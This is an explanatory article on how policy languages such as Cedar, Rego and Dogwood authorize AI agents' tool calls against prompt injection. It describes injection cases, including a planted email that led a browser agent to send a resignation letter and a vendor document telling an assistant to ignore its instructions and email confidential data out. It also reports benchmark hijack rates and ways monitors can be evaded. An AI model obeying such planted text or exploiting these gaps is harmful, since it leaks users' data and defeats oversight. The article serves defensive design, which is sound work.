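# What authorization policy languages can and cannot express for AI agents that read untrusted content

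## How an agent's tool calls are authorized

An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, which are functions that send email, open files, query a database or fetch a web page. Authorization is the decision whether a particular call may go ahead. In ordinary software, developers often write the rules for that decision as a policy in a small declarative language, and a separate engine evaluates the policy whenever someone requests an action. Companies now use the same kind of engine to check agents' tool calls, largely because agents read text that strangers wrote, and the model may follow instructions hidden in it. Policy languages differ in which rules they can express. Rules about a single call are easy to express, while rules about what the agent did earlier or where its data came from are harder. It is far from obvious that a policy engine can help at all with a rule about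 what the agent would have done if some secret had been different.

### The agent loop and prompt injection

An agent runs in a loop. The surrounding program puts the user's request and descriptions of the available tools into the model's context, which is the text the model reads before producing output. The model then outputs either an answer or a tool call, meaning the name of a tool and its arguments (say, `send_email` with a recipient and a body). The program executes the call, appends the result to the context and runs the model again, until the model outputs an answer. The model never accesses the mail server or the disk directly, so the program can block a call before executing it.

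Tool results enter the same context as the user's request, and some of them are untrusted content, meaning text that an outsider could have written, such as a web page or an incoming email. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in that text, which the model may follow. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one from the company's tests of its browser agent. An automated attacker put an email in the user's inbox that told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the resignation letter. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* relays the security company Barracuda's examples of real attacks, including an invoice email with hidden text that told the summarizing assistant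 to add a fake priority task changing a vendor's payment details.

Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, which engineers fixed with parameterised queries. These guarantee that the database engine never interprets a user's input as a command. In a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent. A model predicts the next token from a single sequence, and nothing in that mechanism marks some tokens as commands and others as data. Training can make a model less likely to follow planted text, but it doesn't guarantee that the model never will.

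The measurements fit this view. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Every model was hijacked at least some of the time, from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants had an advantage over real attackers because they could read the preceding conversation before writing their text, and newer models have since been released. But *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, still found an average success rate of 19.6% of attacked runs across 19 models, as judged by a language model (15.4% by a heuristic check), though several of those models are small or old. The exact rates depend heavily on who is attacking and how, and they matter less than the fact that attackers can try again. At 0.5% per attempt,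 about 140 independent attempts would give an even chance of at least one success.

It is therefore safer to assume that a model which reads untrusted content can propose any call its tools allow. David C assesses the impact of an injection as whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) builds the same assumption into FORGE, a system for checking agents' actions. It treats the agent as a component that "may attempt arbitrary actions", and its defence doesn't depend on why the agent attempts one. This is strict for a model that resists 99.5% of attacks, but it also covers an agent that has misunderstood its task. The drawback is that rules can't take the agent's good intentions into account and have to be based on the call itself and what led up to it.

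### The monitor, its facts and its verdicts

A monitor outside the model intercepts each tool call and allows or blocks it under the policy. It has to decide before the call takes effect, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, makes this irreversibility part of the definition of such a gate. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the main argument for placing the check outside the agent: otherwise, one can only hope the agent will follow its rules. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes one such product, a policy engine at the gateway through which an agent reaches its tools. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarizes guidance by people at AWS and the SANS Institute, a security training body, who call refusing tool calls by default the most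 critical pattern in agent security. AWS has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells such an engine, but the reasoning doesn't depend on AWS's endorsement, since a check outside the model keeps working when the model misbehaves.

A monitor can use only the facts supplied to it. In Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language, a request consists of a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource and a context (a record of further details). According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the context for an agent contains the arguments of the tool call. FORGE supplies a wider range of facts, covering events, the organization (such as file classifications and approvals) and provenance, the record of which earlier events or data may have influenced a later one.

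Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that an action the policy denies never executes, provided two conditions hold. The first is complete mediation, which means that every relevant action passes through the monitor before it has any effect. If the agent can also run shell commands over an unmonitored network connection, it can send mail without the email tool, and a rule about that tool won't stop it. The second is faithful observation, which means that the facts correctly describe what happened and what depended on what.

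Given rules and facts, the engine still needs a way to combine rules that disagree. Cedar's procedure has three steps:

1. If any `forbid` rule applies to the request, deny it.
2. Otherwise, if any `permit` rule applies, allow it.
3. Otherwise, deny it.

Step 1 is called "forbid overrides permit", and step 3 is called "deny by default". Suppose one rule permits an assistant to read files and send email, and another forbids email to any address not on a list. The assistant can read files and email listed colleagues. An email to a stranger matches both rules, so the forbid rule overrides the permit rule and the engine refuses the call. A call to a file-deletion tool matches neither rule, so the engine refuses it by default. This default is valuable against an attacker looking for a tool that nobody thought to write a rule about. The order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, and AWS says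 it has proved this for Cedar with automated reasoning.

An evaluation error in Cedar or a missing fact in FORGE can let through a call that a prohibition should have blocked. Cedar skips any rule whose evaluation ends in an error, so if a prohibition fails this way, a `permit` rule may allow the call unless the application checks the reported errors and decides otherwise. Cedar's designers chose this so that one faulty rule would not shut down a working application. FORGE also lets a denial override a permission, but it leaves the default to whoever deploys it and treats any fact it cannot derive as false. If a permission requires an approval, a missing approval record therefore blocks the call, which is annoying but safe. However, a prohibition on releasing confidential data does not stop the release of a file whose label is missing.

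### Five rules for one assistant

Palumbo and colleagues trace a small attack event by event. A user asks an assistant to summarize a vendor's document. The assistant reads the document, which contains a line telling it to ignore its previous instructions and send internal data to an outside address. Next the assistant opens a confidential internal file, and then it proposes an email to an outsider. The names of the tools reveal nothing, since reading files and sending email are what the assistant is for. Suppose that it also manages the user's calendar. Here are five rules that its owner might want:

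- **Rule 1.** Email goes only to approved recipients.
- **Rule 2.** After reading a confidential file, the assistant sends no external email.
- **Rule 3.** The assistant sends no external email that derives from confidential data if untrusted content influenced it.
- **Rule 4.** The meeting times that the assistant offers do not depend on why a slot is busy.
- **Rule 5.** Email to unapproved recipients contains no personal data.

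Nobody would deploy all five together, since Rule 1 already makes Rule 5 redundant. They are different bargains between safety and usefulness.

Rule 1 stops the attack if the planted text names a stranger's address, but not if it names the vendor's own address and the vendor is an approved recipient, as it may well be. Rule 2 stops the attack in both cases, but it also blocks legitimate emails. For example, if a user asks the assistant to read the confidential salary table and send it to the company's outside payroll firm, Rule 2 blocks the email. Rule 3 allows the payroll email because the assistant read no outsider's text before sending it. It still blocks the attack, because there the assistant read both the vendor's document and the confidential file before trying to send the email. If confidential data enters a session only through file reads, Rule 2 blocks everything that Rule 3 blocks,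 as well as some emails that Rule 3 allows.

Rule 4 comes from *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, a scheduling assistant may share whether the user is free or busy, so it may offer Tuesday at ten because that slot is free. But its choice between Tuesday and Wednesday may not depend on whether a busy block elsewhere in the week is a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting. The assistant can break this restriction even though it is permitted to read the calendar, choose slots and send the proposal, and even if the message contains no confidential text.

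Rule 5 is one of Ray's example policies for an email assistant. A program can compare an address with a list, but the monitor needs a classifier to judge from a paragraph's meaning whether it contains personal data, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong. The rule also doesn't protect confidential information that isn't personal. If the confidential file is a merger plan that mentions no individuals, the attack succeeds without violating Rule 5.

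### Whether a monitor can enforce a rule

The expressiveness of a policy language is the set of rules it can state, given the facts it may consult. The second half of that definition does a lot of work. A language that refers only to the current request has no way to mention an earlier file read, so on the face of it Rule 2 is out of reach. But if the surrounding program keeps a flag that records whether the agent has opened a confidential file, and passes the flag in with every request, the same language can state Rule 2 in one line. Claims that a language "can" or "can't" express a rule are easy to get wrong for this reason. Three questions need separate answers:

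- Can the language state the rule?
- Does the monitor have the facts that the rule needs?
- Is watching one run enough to decide it?

Rule 3 is easy to write. Palumbo and colleagues express it in one line of Datalog, a database query language, plus four short helper rules that pass the labels "untrusted" and "sensitive" from event to event. But the rule works only if the system has recorded which tool results the model read before it wrote the email. Rule 5 is also easy to write in any language with a predicate for "contains personal data". A single email can violate it, so the only difficulty is classifying that email correctly.

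Rule 4 can't be checked by watching a single run, or trace, which is the sequence of events in one execution of an agent. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday at ten, which is free. Even a log with every calendar entry isn't enough to tell whether the reason for the busy block affected that choice, because an assistant that ignores reasons could have made the same offer. Running the assistant again with the same free slots and a different reason for the busy block could show whether the reason affects the offer, once randomness is accounted for. Rule 4 is related to noninterference, the requirement that changing secret inputs never changes what an outsider can observe. Even if a policy language can express comparisons between runs, a monitor with only one run can't make them.

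Recent theoretical work draws slightly different distinctions and uses conflicting terms. Pandey and colleagues sort rules by whether a violation shows up in one run or only across several, which they call expressiveness, and by what the monitor can observe. Ray separates what a monitor can represent from what its classifier observes. He also notes that blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, so recordings of an unmonitored agent may be a poor guide to how a monitored one will behave.

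### The AgentDojo benchmark

That complication is one reason to test monitors on live agents. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a common test bed for this, simulates four environments: a Slack team, a travel agency, a bank, and an office workspace with email, calendar and cloud drive. A user task is an ordinary request, such as paying a bill stored in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark inserts the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as the body of an incoming email, and the agent encounters it while working on the user's task.

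Each AgentDojo security case pairs a user task with an injection task from the same environment. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks across four environments, which made 40×6 + 21×5 + 20×7 + 16×9 = 629 cases. Later versions are larger. The *AgentDojo* version in Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of tests, lists 14 injection tasks for the workspace environment, up from 6, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairs in total. Two papers that report AgentDojo results may therefore be based on different cases.

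Debenedetti and colleagues define three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of security cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal. Ordinary code scores the agent by inspecting its output and the state of the environment afterwards, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool a language-model judge. The three measures need to be read together, since a monitor that blocks every call would score very well on attack success but very badly on the other two.

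AgentDojo scores some attacks that no tool-call monitor can block. One injection task in the travel environment is to have the agent tell the user that a particular hotel is gorgeous and worth a visit, which requires no tool call. The benchmark also cannot detect a violation of Rule 4, because its scoring code examines one run at a time.

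## Rules about a single request

Rule 1, which limits email to approved recipients, is the easiest of the five to enforce because a monitor can check it using only the information in the call. Engineers designed policy languages such as Cedar and Rego for rules like this, originally to decide which users of an application may open or change which documents.

### Cedar and Rule 1

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) defines the language precisely enough to treat it as a mathematical function that takes a set of policies, a request and an entity store, and returns Allow or Deny. The request has the four parts described earlier (principal, action, resource and context). The entity store is a table of objects that policies can mention, such as users, groups and files. For each object, it holds some attributes (a file's owner, say) and the object's ancestors, meaning the groups that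 contain it, the groups that contain those groups, and so on. A policy can't read anything beyond the request and the entity store, and it can't change anything.

The application supplies and updates the entity store. The paper's running example is TinyTodo, an application for shared task lists. When Andrew shares a list with the interns, TinyTodo adds the interns' team to the list's group of readers. A policy that lets readers view a list then applies to Aaron, an intern, although it mentions neither him nor the interns.

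A Cedar policy begins with `permit` or `forbid`. Next comes a scope that restricts the principal, action and resource, and then any further conditions. Here is Rule 1:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
unless {
  ["billing@vendor.example", "payroll@firm.example"]
    .contains(context.input.to)
};
```

`context.input.to` is the recipient the model wrote in its tool call. Since Cedar denies by default, a separate `permit` policy has to allow email in general. Because Rule 1 is written as a prohibition, a careless `permit` added later can't override it.

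The rule has to match the way the tool reads its arguments. If the email tool has a "cc" field, the policy must check that field too. A company might approve a whole domain using Cedar's `like` operator and the pattern `"*@vendor.example"`. If the tool accepts several addresses separated by commas, the text `mallory@evil.example, billing@vendor.example` fits the pattern, and Mallory gets the email as well.

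AWS sells Cedar enforcement for agents as Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, which came out of preview in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The product's gateway checks each call, and its list of tools for the agent omits any that the policies would always deny. Under AWS's *Schema constraints*, each tool is an action in the policy and the gateway is the resource. The context holds the tool's arguments and the current time (AWS, *Policy authoring guide*). Customers can't define their own entity types.

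A policy can trust some of these facts more than others. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount that depends on the customer's tier and the quantity ordered. The tier comes from the user's login token, which the model can't alter, but the model writes the quantity. A policy can safely rely on a value the model wrote if the tool will act on that same value. Under Rule 1, a hijacked model can write any recipient, but the policy checks the address the email will go to. But it would be a mistake to give the email tool an argument called `sensitivity` and believe the model when it fills in "public".

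### Rego

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* describes it as inspired by Datalog and extended to JSON, a common text format for nested data. The calling program passes the request to OPA as a JSON document named `input`, and OPA keeps stored facts in another named `data`. A rule gives a name a value if every expression in its body holds, and several rules with the same name act as alternatives. Rule 1 might look like this:

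```
allow if {
  input.tool == "send_email"
  input.args.to in data.approved_recipients
}
```

The word `allow` has no special meaning in Rego, as Cutler and colleagues point out. The policy's author chooses the rule names, and the program that called OPA has to act on the result. Rego is more expressive than Cedar. If a rule body contains a variable, OPA searches the supplied documents for values that make the whole body true, whereas Cedar can only test whether something belongs to a given set or group.

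Rego doesn't allow recursion, though, and recursion is the obvious way to write a rule about influence. An email derives from a file if the model wrote it after reading the file, or after reading something that itself derives from the file. The second half of that definition refers back to the definition. OPA rejects any rule that refers to itself, whether directly or through other rules, before evaluating anything. Open Policy Agent's *rego_recursion_error* gives the reason: policy evaluation should always terminate, and recursive references can't guarantee that. The compiler even rejects a rule that looks up `data[input.path]`, because a request could set the path to the name of the policy that contains the rule. (Cutler and colleagues credit Rego with recursive rules, but OPA's own documentation is the better authority here.)

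Rego instead offers a built-in function, `graph.reachable`, which takes a graph and some starting points and returns every node reachable from them. According to Open Policy Agent's *Graphs*, this covers a common class of recursive rules. Its example is an organization chart in which each unit also gets the access rights of the units below it. Human resources has access to salaries and complaints, the staffing unit below it to interviews, and the internships unit at the bottom to a blog. A single call finds all the units below the chief executive, who therefore gets access to all four resources. The search always ends because a graph has finitely many nodes, so OPA can offer this function and still guarantee that policy evaluation terminates.

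### Identical requests get identical decisions

Rule 2 forbids external email after the assistant has read a confidential file. Consider two runs in which Dana asks her assistant to answer a vendor's question about a delivery date. In run A, the assistant has read only the vendor's message. In run B, Dana first had it summarize a confidential merger plan. Both times, the assistant proposes this call:

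```
principal: User::"dana"
action:    Action::"send_email"
resource:  Gateway::"office"
context:   { input: { to: "billing@vendor.example",
                      body: "Thursday works for us." } }
```

Rule 2 allows the email in run A and forbids it in run B. No set of Cedar policies can do both:

1. Cedar's decision depends only on the policies, the request and the entity store. If all three are the same, the decision is the same.
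2. The two requests match to the last character.
3. The entity stores match too, because the host (the program that runs the agent and calls the policy engine) didn't record the file read in them.
4. So whatever the policies are, both emails get the same decision, and one of the two decisions breaks Rule 2.

A clock in the context doesn't help, since the two runs could happen at the same moment in separate sessions. A more powerful language doesn't help either, because the argument relies only on Cedar's decision being a function of its inputs. It applies equally to Rego, or to a Python function that receives the same inputs and keeps no memory of its own. Inspecting the body of the email wouldn't help, because even "Thursday works for us" could leak information. The vendor's message might have contained a planted instruction to answer "Thursday" if a merger is planned and "Friday" if not.

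A policy that keeps no record of past actions can prevent every violation of Rule 2 only by being much stricter than the rule. If it allows the assistant even one confidential read and one external email, the assistant can do the read first and then send the email. The policy therefore has to block either all confidential reads or all external emails. That may be fine for an assistant that never needs to write to outsiders, but Dana's assistant would be unable either to read the merger plan or to email the vendor.

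AWS's *Temporal policies* calls standard Cedar policies "stateless", and the AWS authoring guide lists session history among the conditions that plain Cedar "cannot express". AgentCore's schema has no place for facts about session history. In other systems, the host can choose what to put in the context and the entity store, which allows two workarounds.

### Workaround 1: a label in the context

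The simpler workaround is the flag mentioned earlier, which the host keeps for each session and passes in the context. In run B the context then contains `confidential_read: true`, so the two requests are no longer identical. If the company's own addresses end in `@ourfirm.example`, Rule 2 becomes:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when {
  context.session.confidential_read &&
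  !(context.input.to like "*@ourfirm.example")
};
```

Real systems already pass facts of this kind. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes how Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, adds a session record to each Cedar request with the user's role, the hour and a count of calls. Cedar can't compute the count from the request alone, so the framework has to keep it.

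The same trick may be possible in AgentCore. Customers can install a request interceptor, which AWS's *Implement custom authentication for tools integration using request Lambda interceptor in AgentCore* describes as custom code that runs on each tool call. The gateway runs it before the Cedar policy, and HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) recommends using it to add facts for the policy to evaluate. Because the schema is fixed, the label would presumably have to be an extra argument of the email tool. The interceptor would have to overwrite whatever the model had written there.

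The policy needs only two conditions, and nearly all of the difficulty is in the code that sets the flag. That code has to recognize confidential material however it arrives, including in a search result that quotes the merger plan or a colleague's email with the plan attached. If the model proposes a file read and an email at the same time, the code has to prevent the email from being sent before the flag changes. It also has to clear the flag at some point, and the start of a new conversation seems natural, unless the assistant saved notes about the plan and can read them later. An auditor can tell from the policy that external email is blocked when `confidential_read` is true, but has to read the host's code to find out what sets and clears the flag.

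Omitting the flag from the context is also dangerous, because the condition then produces an error and Cedar skips the prohibition. A `permit` policy for external email that requires `!context.session.confidential_read` is safer. If the flag is missing, Cedar skips the permission instead, and the email stays blocked unless another policy permits it.

With Rego, the host can pass the whole session log, and the policy can search it with `some event in input.log` and `event.label == "confidential"`. The policy then determines which events matter, and the host only has to keep a complete and correctly labelled log. Cedar can't do this search because it has no loops. It can check whether a set contains a particular record, but the whole record has to match, so a log entry that also contains a file name and a time won't match a record that contains only the label.

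### Workaround 2: provenance as ancestry

A single flag is too coarse for Rule 3, which forbids an external email only if it both derives from confidential data and was influenced by untrusted content. The host can instead represent provenance in Cedar's entity hierarchy. Cedar's `in` operator tests whether one entity is a descendant of another at any distance, so if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C. Developers normally use this for groups of people or nested folders, but they can also use it for data.

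Suppose the host creates an entity for each draft email and each tool result, and makes the sources of an item its parents. The draft's parents might be the text of the merger plan and the vendor's message. The plan in turn has the parent `Label::"confidential"`, and the vendor's message has the parent `Label::"untrusted"`. An entity can have several parents, so the draft is a descendant of both labels. If the host names the draft as the resource of the request, Rule 3 is short:

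```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource in Label::"confidential"
)
when {
  resource in Label::"untrusted" &&
  !(context.input.to like "*@ourfirm.example")
};
```

Cedar evaluates this rule by looking up provenance that the host has already computed. In the formal definition by Cutler and colleagues, `A in B` is true if A and B are the same entity or if B is among the ancestors that the store lists for A. They object to a similar arrangement in Rego, where a user could compute all group memberships in advance, because it moves "a substantial chunk of authorization logic" into the application. Their objection applies equally to a Cedar policy whose host has to compute where every piece of data came from.

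The hierarchy also can't contain cycles, which is natural for groups but not for files. If the assistant reads `notes.txt`, writes a summary and saves it back to `notes.txt`, the file becomes its own ancestor. The host can avoid this by creating a new entity for each version of the file. If the host doesn't register a draft, the prohibition doesn't apply to it, because `in` returns false for an entity that isn't in the store (unless both sides are the same entity), and Cedar doesn't report an error.

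Rego can again do part of this work. If the host passes only the direct links between items, `graph.reachable` finds everything the draft derives from, and the policy can then search the results. This allows rules such as "no email may combine data from two different clients". In Cedar, the policy author would need a condition for every pair of clients or a ready-made list of the clients involved. Styra, the company that created OPA, warns that `graph.reachable` can be slow on large graphs and shows how to run the search in a database instead.

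In both languages the host still has to supply the direct links, which is the hardest part. A language model writes its email after reading everything in its context, and the output doesn't come with a list of the passages that affected it. A cautious host links the draft to every item in the context. Once the assistant has read the merger plan, every later draft in that session counts as confidential, and the policy, though meant to be precise about data, blocks almost as much as the session flag does. A host that instead guesses which items affected the draft will sometimes leave out a link that mattered, and the policy can't detect the omission.

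### Why the designers accept these limits

Cedar's designers deliberately left out loops and state changes. AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe* explains that without loops, evaluation always ends, usually in time proportional to the size of the input and at worst to its square. Because policies cannot change state, the engine can also evaluate them in parallel.

Cedar is faster than Rego, but the difference matters little for agents. In tests on three sample applications, Cutler and colleagues found that Cedar's median decision was about 43 to 81 times faster than Rego's. Most of the authors worked at AWS, and the comparison favours Cedar in one respect, because the Rego policies had to search through nested groups on every request while the timing left out loading Cedar's entity data. Rego's median time in the largest file-sharing test was 676 microseconds.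 A model usually takes far longer than that to write a tool call, so a user would not notice the difference.

Repeatable decisions and automated analysis are better reasons. AWS chose Cedar for agents because, it argues, natural language is too ambiguous for security rules and general-purpose languages such as Python are too hard to analyze. An auditor without technical training can read Cedar policies, and software can prove facts about them before deployment. AWS also promises the same decision for identical requests "regardless of evaluation order or system state". This makes decisions easy to reproduce and audit, but the agent's earlier actions are part of the system state, so a language that keeps this promise cannot express Rule 2.

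Cedar's proof tools don't work on conditions about past events. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, that is why AWS put such conditions into a separate language, Dogwood, and left Cedar unchanged. The need for termination and speed alone wouldn't justify leaving these conditions out of Cedar, since a program can check a finite log in bounded time.

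## Rules about what happened earlier in a session

Cedar can express Rule 2, which forbids external email after the assistant has read a confidential file, only if the host records the read and passes that record to Cedar. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, a language that moves this record-keeping into the policy engine. The engine logs each tool call and its result, and a Dogwood policy specifies which past events matter. Dogwood accepts every Cedar policy unchanged and adds a new kind of condition, `when temporal`. According to InfoQ, the interpreter evaluates this condition against the log and writes the result into a field of the Cedar context, and Cedar then makes the decision. This works like the session flag described earlier, except that an auditor can read in the policy what sets the flag and how long it lasts.

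### The logic behind Dogwood

Dogwood's temporal conditions use part of metric first-order temporal logic, a notation for describing sequences of timestamped events. Formulas in this logic can refer to other moments in the sequence (temporal), limit the time between them (metric), and contain variables that stand for data (first-order). With variables, a formula can require that two events concern the same account without specifying which account. For now, Dogwood conditions refer only to the past and the current call.

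Two operators do most of the work. Number the events in the log in order, and let event *i* be the call that the engine is deciding on:

- `formerly within w A` is true at event *i* if A was true at event *i* or an earlier event, no more than *w* before it.
- `A since within w B` is true at event *i* if B was true at some event *j* in that same window, and A has been true at every event after *j*, up to and including *i*.

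Adding `since` to a policy language lets it express one-time approvals. For example, a rule can allow a bank transfer only if no transfer has completed since an approval given within the last hour. Once a transfer completes, the rule blocks further transfers until someone approves again.

Two further operators are `count`, which counts the matching events in a window, and `sum`, which adds up a number in those events, such as the amount of a transfer. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that `count` counts events rather than people, so one manager who approves twice would satisfy a rule that requires two approvals.

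The same guide defines three kinds of event:

| Event | When AgentCore records it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | when it authorizes a call | the call's arguments |
| `response` | when the tool returns successfully | the arguments and the tool's output |
| `error` | when a policy denies the call or the tool fails | the arguments |

The engine already counts a call as a `request` while deciding whether to allow it. This is convenient for spending limits, which should include the transfer under consideration, but it can cause mistakes in other rules. A rule meant to forbid a transfer within a minute of another transfer's `request` would also match the current transfer's `request`, so it would forbid every transfer. The policy's author has to match the earlier transfer's `response` instead, because the current transfer doesn't have one yet.

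### Rule 2, event by event

Suppose the file tool returns each file's classification along with its text. With AgentCore's long action names shortened, Rule 2 becomes:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    Action::"read_file"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      output.classification: "confidential"
    }
}
unless {
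  context.input.to like "*@ourfirm.example"
};
```

The `unless` part is ordinary Cedar and exempts internal email. Here is the attack on the assistant from the first section, assuming that separate `permit` rules allow file reads and email in general:

| Time | Event | Has a confidential file come back? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | `request`: read the vendor's document | no | allow |
| 9:00 | `response`: the document, with the planted instruction | no | |
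| 9:01 | `request`: read the merger plan | no | allow |
| 9:01 | `response`: the plan, classified "confidential" | yes | |
| 9:02 | `request`: email an outside address | yes | deny |
| 9:05 | `request`: email a colleague | yes, but the address is internal | allow |

AgentCore logs the denied email as an `error`. If the assistant had not read the merger plan, the engine would have allowed the same email.

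Like the session flag, the rule works only if something recognizes confidential text. A company would need a condition for each tool that can return it, and each of those tools would have to label its output correctly.

AWS also says that AgentCore records a `response` shortly after the call completes, and tells developers to wait for that record before sending a call that depends on it. A late record only delays a legitimate call if the rule is a permission, but under a prohibition such as Rule 2, an email requested before the record arrives goes through. This is unlikely because models usually take long enough to write an email, but a company could prevent it by giving confidential files their own tool. The policy could then match the `request` to read a confidential file, which AgentCore records when it authorizes the call.

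### Order in time is not influence

When written in Dogwood, Rule 2 still blocks external emails unrelated to the confidential file. The log shows that the read came before the email, but temporal logic cannot express whether the read affected the email. Temporal logic can compare times and data, so a policy author who wants to know where a value came from has to check whether it equals a value seen earlier.

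A rule that AWS calls output-to-input integrity permits a transfer only if an earlier balance lookup in the session returned the destination account number. In Dogwood, this takes a single comparison, `output.accountId: context.input.toAccount`, inside a `formerly` condition. The rule is useful when a model makes up an account number or gets a digit wrong.

But two values can be equal without one deriving from the other. Suppose the agent has looked up two customers' accounts to compare them, and a planted email tells it to pay the second. The rule allows the transfer because the account number appeared in a lookup, even though the model chose the recipient on the attacker's advice. An attacker who is a customer of the same bank could also have the agent look up his own account first. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) claims that a similar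 rule stops an attacker from steering an investment agent towards another client's portfolio. The claim fails if the agent looks up the other client, which the planted text can tell it to do.

Data that is derived from a source but no longer equal to it is a worse problem for confidentiality. A rule could forbid any email whose body equals the text of a confidential file, but an email that added "Hi" at the top, or that summarized or translated the file, would still get through. A permission that requires equality unnecessarily refuses a reformatted account number, whereas a prohibition based on equality allows a reworded secret to be sent. Equality checks therefore suit permissions for identifiers that an agent must copy exactly, such as account numbers, but are nearly useless for recognizing leaks.

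Following data through several steps is harder still. A temporal condition can follow a fixed number of steps if the log connects each step to the next, but following chains of any length normally requires recursion, which Rego also prohibits. Standard metric first-order temporal logic has no recursion, and none of the operators that AWS documents for AgentCore adds it. InfoQ describes Dogwood's core as a subset of that logic, so Dogwood probably can't express the general definition of derivation that Rule 3 requires.

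### Three transfers against one cap

Dogwood handles running totals better, provided the author adds up the right events. InfoQ relays a case from AWS in which a policy caps transfers at $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once. Agents often make parallel calls like this. The prohibition might contain the following condition:

```
exists (spent: Long).
  (sum usd for (usd: Long), (k: Timepoint). where (
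    formerly within 1h (
      Action::"transfer"::request{
        eventResource: resource,
        input.amount: usd
      } && tp(k)
    ))) == spent
  && spent > 5000
```

The variable `k` holds each event's position in the log, so that three transfers of the same amount count three times. If the author writes `response` in place of `request`, the policy looks almost the same but decides differently, because all three calls arrive before any transfer has completed:

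| Transfer | Sum of responses | Decision | Sum of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

If the rule sums responses, $6,000 leaves the account. This would happen even if the agent waited for each transfer to complete, because the sum at the third request would be $4,000, which is under the cap. Adding the current request's amount to the sum would fix the sequential case but not the parallel one, where each transfer would still be checked as if it were the first.

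Summing requests works because AgentCore decides on only one request per session at a time, so each decision can take the previous ones into account. The cap can be stricter than necessary, though, because a transfer that AgentCore authorizes but the bank rejects still counts towards it. A transfer that the policy denies doesn't count, since AgentCore logs it as an `error`.

One-time approvals have the same weakness. AWS's rule checks that no transfer has had a `response` since the approval, so two transfers requested in quick succession can both rely on one approval if neither has completed. Checking for a `request` instead wouldn't work, because the current transfer's own request would match and the rule would never permit anything. Comparing the number of transfer requests with the number of approvals would probably work, but the rule would be longer and harder to read.

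### Permissions that undo each other

AWS's demonstration of temporal policies contains another kind of mistake. A fictional bank's requirements for its investment agent include an adviser's approval for trades above $25,000 and a recent price quote for every trade. AWS writes each requirement as a separate `permit` rule for the same action, but a request needs only one applicable `permit`, so a trade that meets one requirement can skip the others. As published, the policies allow a $30,000 trade with a fresh quote and no approval, because the quote rule permits it. AWS's table of expected results lists an unapproved trade of that size as denied.

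AWS intends another rule in the demonstration to withdraw the right to trade after 15 minutes without contact with the adviser, but the published version permits trades only when there has been no such contact. The rule for the $60,000 cap adds up a cost field in price lookups instead of the trade amounts.

None of these mistakes comes from a limit of the language. The bank could state each requirement as a prohibition (forbid the trade unless there is an approval), and then every requirement would have to hold. But if the company that designed Dogwood publishes an example with these mistakes, customers will probably make similar ones. Cedar's automated analysis also doesn't cover temporal conditions.

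### What counts as a session

A temporal condition in AgentCore refers only to the current session. The program that calls the gateway chooses a session ID and sends it with each request. AgentCore combines this ID with the user's identity, so two users can't share a history. A new session starts with an empty log, so Rule 2 allows external email again, even if the merger plan is still in the model's context.

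AWS points out that callers can get around a rate limit by starting new sessions, and states in its authoring guide that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. The problem is smaller for prompt injection, because the attacker influences the model's output, while the host usually sets the session ID in ordinary code. A careful host would keep the same ID for as long as the model's context lasts. However, AWS's advice to make sessions as narrow as possible is sensible for speed, since each session can have only one authorization request in progress, but bad for Rule 2.

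Two situations need particular care:

- **A request without a session ID.** AWS's user guide says that AgentCore rejects it if the engine has a temporal policy, while the demonstration says that AgentCore generates a new ID. Under the second behaviour, a host that forgot the header would get an empty history with every call, and Rule 2 would never block anything. The user guide is the likelier of the two to be up to date, but a company should test this before relying on it.
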